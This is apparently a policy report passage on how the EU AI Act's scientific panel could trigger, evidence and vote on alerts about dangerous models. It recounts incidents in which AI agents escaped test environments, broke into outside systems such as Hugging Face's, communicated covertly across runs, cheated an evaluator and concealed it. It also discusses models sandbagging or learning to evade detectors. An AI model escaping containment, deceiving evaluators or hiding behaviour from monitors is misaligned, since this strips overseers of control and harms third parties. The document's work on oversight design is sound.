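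An alert is also a claim of harm, so a warning panel shouldn't copy the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries directly. They would delay alerts at the stage when a developer could still change a model easily. How strict a boundary should be depends on how much harm would result from a false alarm and from a missed danger.

Like the committees that monitor clinical trials, a warning panel should set its boundary before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can move it if they are inconvenient. The panel should also remain free to use its judgement once results cross the boundary, just as a trial committee can advise continuing if other data support doing so. Crossing the boundary should oblige the panel to examine the model and record a decision, but should not trigger an alert automatically.

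A clinical trial's sponsor can reject the monitoring committee's advice but normally can't keep the interim results from it. An AI developer, by contrast, usually runs the tests itself and sees the results first, so it can keep a fixed rule from setting off an alert by controlling the measurement.

### AI measurements that could carry a rule

A training compute threshold is easy to write into a rule and hard to cross by accident. But every leading model crosses it, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which produces more ability with less compute.

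Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, are more direct evidence of danger, but they are easier to manipulate. A developer could give the model too little time to finish the tasks, test a weaker version than the one its staff use, or train the model to do badly on that kind of task. The rule would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the score, and somebody independent should repeat at least some of the tests. Testing dozens of versions of a model also makes it more likely that one of them will set off an alert by chance.

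Even a test score that hasn't been manipulated can fail to reveal danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in didn't improve their scores. A panel that issued alerts only when scores crossed a threshold would have had no reason to act.

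A rule about escapes would have worked better. Such a rule could require the panel to review any model that gets from a closed test environment to the internet without permission. One escape would be enough to trigger a review, so the rule needs no statistics. But it works only if the developer notices the escape and admits to it. A company that watches its models closely will find more escapes than a careless one, and if reporting them brings only trouble, it may watch them less closely.

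The nearest AI equivalent to a trial's interim data is probably the rate of suspicious behaviour during training. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to probe off-limits systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. A panel checking those rates at set intervals might have seen them cross a boundary before the break-in. But OpenAI did the review with detection software it had improved using lessons from the incident, and the earlier version might not have shown the trend. Developers could also make this measurement unreliable by training models to avoid setting off the detector, since a model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

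### Incident reports as a feed

Mandatory incident reports give officials some of this information without their asking. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. American states have since introduced them too.

| Rule | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
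| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU wording comes from Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. The network adds that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a developer to stay silent.

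A deadline matters only if the event counts as an incident. California's law counts a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so a developer could dispute whether that law covers it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says the break-in was reportable under the EU Act, but future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the EU's scientific panel.

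Developers can also fail to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the EU has acknowledged OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required.

Serious-incident reports under the EU Act go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The panel's founding rules don't entitle it to copies. If the AI Office had to forward every report to the panel, and the panel had to record within a few days whether any member would look into it, the reports would become a fixed trigger that no official could block.

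### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July break-in is a useful test of all three triggers because OpenAI later published a dated account of it. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to find out how capable they were.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent in training reached the internet without permission and used an improvised message board | An OpenAI team |
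| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | OpenAI's incident managers, who didn't know about the message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents under evaluation broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
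| 20 July | OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

The AI Office could hardly have asked the panel about the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part. Senior Commission officials were commenting on it by 31 July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026), but the panel did not hold its special meeting on the subject until 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then the AI Office had sent developers its first requests for information, and it later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents without any alert. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January.

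The members could have acted on their own from 21 July, when OpenAI's statement identified a model and included an admission that was easily enough reason to suspect danger. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July might have worried them, but an alert has to name a model, and they did not yet have one to name.

They would still have had trouble writing a good alert that month. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that the research model was a prototype it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. An alert would therefore have concerned a model that was switched off and perhaps outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a safer subject, but OpenAI didn't publish its full technical report until 26 August.

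The UN's scientific panel worked from much the same public record and published its assessment on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). An alert can be much shorter than a scientific brief, so the EU panel could probably have sent one in August, though that would still have been several weeks after the break-in.

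The date of an alert under a fixed rule depends on what the rule measures. The compute rule would almost certainly have triggered an alert before the break-in, since OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the panel would have learned only that the model was large. A rule based on ExploitGym scores might never have triggered an alert.

A rule about escapes could have set off an alert in late May. If OpenAI had treated what its team saw then as a reportable incident, a report would have been due by 3 June at the latest under a 72-hour deadline, or by 15 June under a 15-day deadline. The attacks on outside systems began on 9 July, so even the longer deadline would have left more than three weeks to act. The EU panel had existed since 1 June. If the deadlines had run only from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, the reports would have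 been due on 23 July and 4 August, after the company had told the public.

Of the three triggers, only a fixed rule could have brought the problem to the panel in time, and only if OpenAI had recognised the escape and reported it. Even then, the members might not have sent an alert. In early June they would have had a report of an agent that got onto the internet during training, and they could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI just needed to fix the security gap.

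## What the panel may see of a model

To decide whether the escape in late May was a simple security gap or something worse, panel members would have had to read the records of what the agent did, and only OpenAI had them. Access to a model ranges from documents that anyone can download to the inside of the model itself:

| What the panel can see | Question it can settle | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
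| Public documents | Is the developer's published safety argument sound on its own terms? | Whether the developer left out bad results |
| The developer's full test reports | Did it summarise its own tests fairly? | Whether the tests were any good |
| The model, by querying it | Can it do a given dangerous thing? | Rare behaviour, and what it does inside the company |
| Internal logs and incident records | Has it already done so, and how did staff respond? | Anything the developer failed to record |
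| Weights and training details | Is it hiding an ability? How much computing power went into it? | How people will use it |

The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. If training on a few extra examples makes its score on a dangerous task rise sharply, the model probably already had the ability but wasn't showing it.

A developer can publish an accurate summary that still leaves out a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. Only readers of the private version could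 have known how close the company thought it was to the threshold of two.

Querying a model is a good way to find common problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the same kind of hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Panel members can query any released model as ordinary customers, but they get the version with safeguards, so they couldn't repeat this test without the developer's help.

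Logs are far better than a panel's own tests for finding rare behaviour. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a panel would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

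Logs are useful only if they are searched well, though. Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so outside access helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

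### What access changed for METR

METR has read private versions of Anthropic's risk reports, so its reviews are some of the best evidence on what an outside expert learns from confidential material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. The review is based only on the internal version of the August report.

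The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

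Monitoring matters to Anthropic's argument because one of the eight main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. The withheld examples apparently didn't change METR's overall answer, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. A warning panel would want to know that, because if a model is safe mainly for lack of capability, the next model may not be safe.

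METR also relied on private material to judge an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The company gave METR an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

METR then got much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already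 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

That work took at least 27 person-weeks. Three members of the EU panel would each need about nine weeks of full-time work to match it, and they have other jobs. Even with the same documents, the panel would probably learn less than METR did unless the Commission paid for members' time or gave them staff.

None of this shows how much access changes a judgement. METR did not publish a verdict based on the public evidence alone before it read the private material, and all these cases involve the same company, which chose to give METR access. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

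### How the EU panel asks for documents

The EU panel doesn't depend on an invitation from the developer, but it does depend on the AI Office. Article 91(3) of the AI Act lets the panel ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's founding rules set out the steps:

1. The rapporteur for a task writes a request, naming the people who will read the material and explaining why they need it.
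2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can ask for more details, in which case the two weeks run only from the day it has them. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
4. If it agrees, the Commission may send the developer a formal request.
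5. The rapporteur promises in writing to use the material only for the stated purpose, and describes how the readers will protect it. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, read the material for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend.

The rules don't say how long the access in step 6 should last. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) had proposed access for the length of the task plus 30 days. That would at least let the panel answer questions about an alert after sending it.

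Step 1 is difficult because only an appointed rapporteur can request documents. Members may start work on an alert without permission, but they don't appoint rapporteurs. One article of the rules gives that job to the Commission and another gives it to the secretariat, but neither requires an appointment for an alert that members began themselves. The AI Office can't veto such an alert, but it could leave the people writing it unable to request evidence.

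The test of necessity is also hard to meet. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task, yet an alert requires only "reason to suspect" a risk. The AI Office could answer that members suspicious enough to ask for documents can already send an alert. The rapporteur must also show that the request is no broader than necessary, which is hard without knowing what documents exist. The AI Office could make this easier by requiring each developer to list its test reports and incident files, and giving the list to the panel.

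The AI Office has to report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests and its own decisions, which is a modest check on refusals. But the route covers only material that the Commission obtained at the panel's request. It doesn't cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the AI Office's recent questions, even though the panel contributed some of those questions. The panel would see those answers only if the AI Office chose to share them.

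A hearing is easier to arrange. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one to gather evidence for an alert. However, the Commission must publish the participants' names and the conclusions, so a hearing is poorly suited to gathering confidential information.

The panel has to rely on Article 92 for direct access to a model. This article lets the AI Office test a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Office can do this to judge whether a developer is complying with the law, if documents have not been enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these evaluations, and they can come from the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

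So the deepest access will often come after an alert, too late to help the panel decide whether to issue it. And if the Commission thinks that evaluating a model could compromise a member's independence on a task already under way, it must give that task to someone else. The panel could then lose the person who knows the model best just as it is drafting an alert.

### The developers' case for secrecy

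Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It offers selected evaluators deep access instead. By October, six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic could still require them to redact sensitive findings.

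Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish a document, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from people who have promised in writing not to reveal it and have no ties to a rival. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, after METR's staff had read it. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is a real concern about what competitors might read.

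The kind of danger the panel is investigating also matters. Records of an agent breaking into a server probably contain little that would help a competitor train a better model, but evidence that a company's research is speeding up might contain a lot.

Attackers also target evaluators, which strengthens the security argument. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Sixty researchers with confidential files on their own laptops would be easier to attack.

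The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three readers and 45% with 60. The 1% is invented, and a secure system that doesn't allow downloads should lower the real figure, but a developer is right to care how many people have access.

The risk of misuse is the best reason to limit access to a few people. If a model has written workable instructions for making a pathogen, the transcript is dangerous, and most panel members couldn't judge it anyway. They would only need to know that the panel's biologists had read it and thought the instructions would work.

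Secrecy has a drawback even when it is justified. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view. Publishing also lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. A METR report that Cotra worked on, about the Hugging Face break-in, describes its methods but leaves out the prompts it used.

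A panel should follow Cotra's advice where it can, but it shouldn't wait until all its evidence is fit to publish. An alert goes to the AI Office, which is allowed to read confidential material. The model might also be in wide use before its developer agreed to publish the logs.

### Voting on evidence that most members can't read

An alert needs 31 yes votes, but normally only three members may read the documents obtained for it, so at least 28 of those votes must come from members who haven't. Careful scientists may well refuse to back a claim they can't check, so confidential evidence could make an alert harder to send, even if it's the most damning the panel has.

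FDA committees largely avoid this problem because the agency's staff analyze the data for them. Companies give the FDA detailed data on individual patients, and its reviewers run their own analyses. Every committee member receives briefing documents from both the company and the FDA, so they all vote on the same material. When the committee considered aducanumab, its members could read the doubts of the agency's statistician.

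AI Office staff could write a similar paper for all 60 members, but the rapporteur should write a separate one. Developers don't routinely send the office their raw test records, and its evaluation unit is small. The office's paper would also be least useful to the panel when the office was reluctant to act.

The panel could hold closed sessions, as data monitoring committees do in clinical trials. The company can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, then leaves before the members look at the results for each treatment group. Everyone who votes has seen the data, but these committees often have fewer than ten members. A closed session for 60 people would be much harder to keep secret and difficult to hold at short notice.

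A cleared subgroup would be more manageable. If twelve members could read the documents, an alert would still need at least 19 votes from members who couldn't, but they would hear from twelve colleagues instead of three. But whoever chose the twelve would have a lot of influence over the result. The Commission would also have to change its rules, which let only the rapporteur and contributors read the documents.

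A confidential annex to the alert would have few drawbacks, since the AI Office already holds the documents. It would let officials trace each claim to its source. But it wouldn't help the panel members who have to vote before the alert goes out, unless they could read it too.

The easiest remedy is a summary that the rapporteur vouches for. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states at the start that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. A rapporteur could likewise mark each claim in a draft alert as resting on public evidence, confidential evidence or both.

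But a summary can make the evidence look clearer than it is. METR found that much of the redacted material from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure which was right. A single rapporteur's reading could easily hide that uncertainty. The two contributors should write their own summaries before comparing notes with the rapporteur. All three should also record what they think of the public evidence before they open the confidential files, so that the other members can see how much the files changed their views.

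The founding rules may not allow even a detailed summary. They restrict access to "the requested information", which could cover what the documents say as well as the documents themselves, and they forbid members to divulge anything confidential. A rapporteur who told the other 57 members enough to persuade them might be breaking the rules.

The panel's rules of procedure, which the secretariat has to publish, would be the natural place to settle this. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' declarations of confidentiality and commitment but no rules of procedure, so the panel may not have adopted any yet. The rules will have to cover confidentiality and voting. They could also define what a summary may contain, but they couldn't give more members access to the documents, because the Commission's regulation limits that access.

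The Commission can amend the regulation without reopening the AI Act, and should do so to let any member who is about to vote on an alert read the evidence on a secure system for a few days. The rapporteur and contributors should summarise, rather than share, instructions that could help someone cause mass harm and details that would let a rival copy a training method. All 60 members have already signed declarations of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks one.

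## What evidence an alert should contain

After reading what they can about a model, panel members have to decide whether it justifies an alert. That depends on how sure they must be, which lawyers call the standard of proof, and on what kind of evidence they have. People often confuse the two. A laboratory test can prove that a model broke into a simulated network, but it can still be quite uncertain whether anybody will use the model to break into a real one.

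### How sure the panel must be

In English-speaking countries, criminal courts convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Article 90's "reason to suspect" is a lower standard than either. Courts avoid putting numbers on these standards, but the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges about them in the early 1980s. The judges' average answers were roughly 90% for "beyond a reasonable doubt" and 30% for "reasonable suspicion", which is probably the closest American equivalent to Article 90's wording. On that reading, members could properly send an alert if they saw a one-in-three chance that a model was dangerous, even though about two in three such alerts would be false alarms.

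A suspicion still needs facts to support it. In competition cases, the European Commission must have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it inspects a company's offices. In 2020 the EU's General Court partly annulled the Commission's decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had too little evidence for one of its suspicions.

OpenAI applied an even lower standard of evidence to its own model GPT-6 Astra before release, when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of cyber capability on its scale. A developer can sensibly take precautions on that basis, but a panel shouldn't send alerts on it, because outsiders can rarely rule out anything about a model they haven't tested.

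The bar should be low mainly because the panel often couldn't meet a high one. An alert lets the Commission demand documents and test the model "for the purpose of assessing the matter", so much of the proof will come after the alert.

The panel can send an alert when it is only 30% sure that a model is dangerous, but it should be nearly certain that the events and test results in the alert are real. An inquiry takes up the time of a small AI Office staff, and news that a majority of the panel suspects a model could lose its developer customers, even if the office later clears it. Members might also get into the habit of sending alerts about anything that worries them. These problems are better reasons to check the facts than to wait for certainty about the danger.

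### From the legal minimum to a usable alert

Under Article 90(3), which the European Commission publishes with the rest of the Act, an alert must be "duly reasoned" and include at least three things: a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts with the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant. A two-page letter could meet this requirement without giving the panel's confidence, describing how anyone tested the model or asking the AI Office for anything in particular. A fuller template would have eight parts:

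1. The claim: which model could cause what harm, and to whom
2. The observed facts, with the source and date of each
3. The inference that leads from the facts to the claim
4. The conditions of each test
5. Rival explanations of the same facts
6. The panel's confidence in each step
7. What would change the panel's mind
8. The action it wants from the AI Office

If an alert states its facts separately from its inferences, an official can accept that a break-in happened while disputing what it means. Otherwise, someone who doubts the conclusion may dismiss the facts as well.

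The panel also needs to define its words for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but about 55% to 75% in British intelligence assessments. Sixty people from different fields could easily vote for the same word while having different probabilities in mind.

Parts of this template have a precedent in AI testing. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, notable disagreements over what the results mean, and the findings that would count against the conclusion. Where publishing a detail could help someone misuse a model, they recommend giving it to an independent third party and including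 that party's statement in the report. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it fully after running a poor test.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A capability test is good evidence of what a model can do under test conditions, but much weaker evidence of harm, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The score can also understate or overstate what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models' measured capability changes when evaluators allow them more computing power, so a tight limit can hide an ability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test.

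A second evaluator helps with both problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, which is just as useful for a panel to know.

Incidents are direct evidence of harm, but it is often unclear which model was responsible. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses. The panel couldn't write an alert about these attacks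 without a model to name. In the Hugging Face break-in, the models and victims were identified, but one episode in a developer's own tests can't establish how often such incidents will happen in ordinary use.

A developer's own risk report may be the only source on what happens inside the company. It deserves more trust when it contains bad news, such as OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, though bad news can also work as advertising because it tells customers that the model is powerful. The panel should be more sceptical of reassurance, as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's report. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still didn't refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other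 defences, including monitoring, and the percentage doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers would be to an attacker.

Expert forecasts help show how much time there is to act. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February. Those rates imply growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year. Newer models then beat the revised trend too. These errors suggest that the panel shouldn't assume danger is far off. However, a forecast about models in general doesn't establish a "concrete identifiable risk" from any one of them.

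### What happened and what might follow

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to combine several of these kinds of evidence when it wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. Its September 2026 paper, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. It finds that OpenAI's agents, with no human directing the individual steps, got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

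The brief treats what might follow as a separate question. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it gives no probability or date for a severe case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its press release that the brief doesn't predict severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An alert should include a similar statement, because readers tend to take "we don't know" as either a hidden warning or a reassurance.

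The brief notes that some experts find the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, plausible while others find them highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate" of their likelihood exists. This is reasonable in a scientific review, but an alert about a specific harm should include the panel's judgment of how likely that harm is. An official deciding whether to open an inquiry needs to know whether the panel considers it a remote possibility or about as likely as not. The UN panel also made no recommendations, but an alert should include at least one.

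The press release is less careful than the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with other research to support it. Most people will read only an alert's summary, so the rapporteur should check that the summary claims no more than the full text.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel's brief blames the model for OpenAI's failure. In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, enforced norms weakly and removed the legitimate options, so the agents did what they had been built to do. They also object to a passage in which agents "willingly" risk their reward for the group, as if they had human motives. The panel partly agrees about the cause. In its press release, it calls overlooked cybersecurity basics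 the "default interpretation" of the incident.

The alert should set out both explanations and consider what the AI Office ought to do under each. Better isolation of the test environment might be enough if OpenAI was merely careless. If training had led the models to adopt aims of their own, the office would also need to examine how OpenAI trained them. The office should ask for the training and security records in either case, so the panel could request them without first settling which explanation is right.

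### A draft alert about two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks) to date. A security firm helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A panel could turn the results into an alert along these lines, with OpenAI's point of contact at the top:

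| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | The panel has reason to suspect that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise some European companies' networks without human help if an attacker bypassed the models' safeguards or stole the models. |
| Observed facts | GPT-6.2 Astra compromised AISI's simulated network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted way in. |
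| Test conditions | The cyber safeguards were off. No security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. The GPT-6.2 Astra tested was a pre-release version. |
| Inference | Some real networks have weaker defences than the simulated one. An attacker who already had a foothold in one of them could probably use these models to do the rest. |
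| Rival explanations | The extra access did most of the work. The models exploited a flaw in the simulation. The network was easy because it was small. |
| Confidence | Almost certain (over 95%) that the reported results are accurate. More likely than not (over 50%) that the models could compromise some weakly defended networks from a foothold. No estimate of how often attackers could get past the safeguards. |
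| What would change the panel's mind | The models fail once AISI corrects the setup. Human defenders reliably stop them. Independent testers try hard to bypass the public versions' safeguards and can't. |
| Action sought | The AI Office should obtain OpenAI's safeguard tests, its record of known bypasses and its plans for preventing theft of the models. It should also have independent experts test the public versions. |

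Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. But that interval applies only to further runs on the same network. As evidence about companies in general, the test is a sample of one, however many times it is repeated.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures weaken the first rival explanation. Sol apparently started with the same extra access, so the setup error can't have been enough by itself. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompting. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra has found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in real browsers and operating systems, so it also looks less likely that the models exploited a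 quirk of the simulation.

Members would argue most about the middle confidence estimate. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The agency added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. The draft extends that judgement from Britain to the EU, which seems fair, but the panel should tell readers that it has done so.

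### The same alert without its conditions

A panel member might shorten all this to "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network in five hours for $50, and it succeeds every time." Each part has some basis in AISI's results, but OpenAI could quickly rebut the claim. The public can't use the model with its safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake had given the model a head start. Five hours and $50 was the best of the twelve runs, while the median was 15.4 hours and $168. OpenAI could also quote the NCSC, which takes the danger seriously but cautioned that the results are not "proof" of an ability to break into every well-defended organisation.

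The AI Office could then close the alert without learning anything about the version on sale. Its staff would probably trust the next alert less, because the panel had left out a setup error that AISI had disclosed.

The longer draft is harder to dismiss because it turns each limit of the evidence into a question for the office to investigate. OpenAI can't rebut it just by pointing out that AISI switched the safeguards off, since the alert already includes that fact and a request for evidence that the safeguards work. For an alert about stolen models, the test without safeguards is more relevant because a thief could try to remove them.

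Leaving out some facts would also make the danger look smaller than it is. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than the test showed. A fair alert would include that warning alongside the limits.

### Strong evidence and late alerts

A panel that insists on strong evidence may send its alerts too late. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's head warned of a coming rise in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Exploited weaknesses and AI-assisted attacks may not be quite the same measure, but the increase seems to have begun well before officials could confirm it. Test results can also be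 late. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI launched it within days, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after that.

There is little direct evidence, even in the research on FDA committees, for the usual objection that sending weak alerts early achieves nothing because officials ignore them. Still, a small office with no duty to investigate will probably set aside a vague warning before a precise one.

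The panel can avoid most of this conflict by making a smaller claim sooner. If AISI had shared its results on 14 November, members could have drafted the facts and conditions that week and sent the alert while the question of the safeguards was still open. They wouldn't have needed to know whether criminals could use the model, because the inquiry would investigate that. But they should never guess at the facts or leave out the conditions to save time.

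An early alert will sometimes need correcting. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in changed over the summer as investigators learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that this was not a failure of public reporting, because dated corrections preserve what people knew at the time and why the account changed. The panel's rapporteur should likewise send dated corrections of fact as they arise, and go back to the members only if a correction undermines the claim they voted for.

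## How a panel votes and reports disagreement

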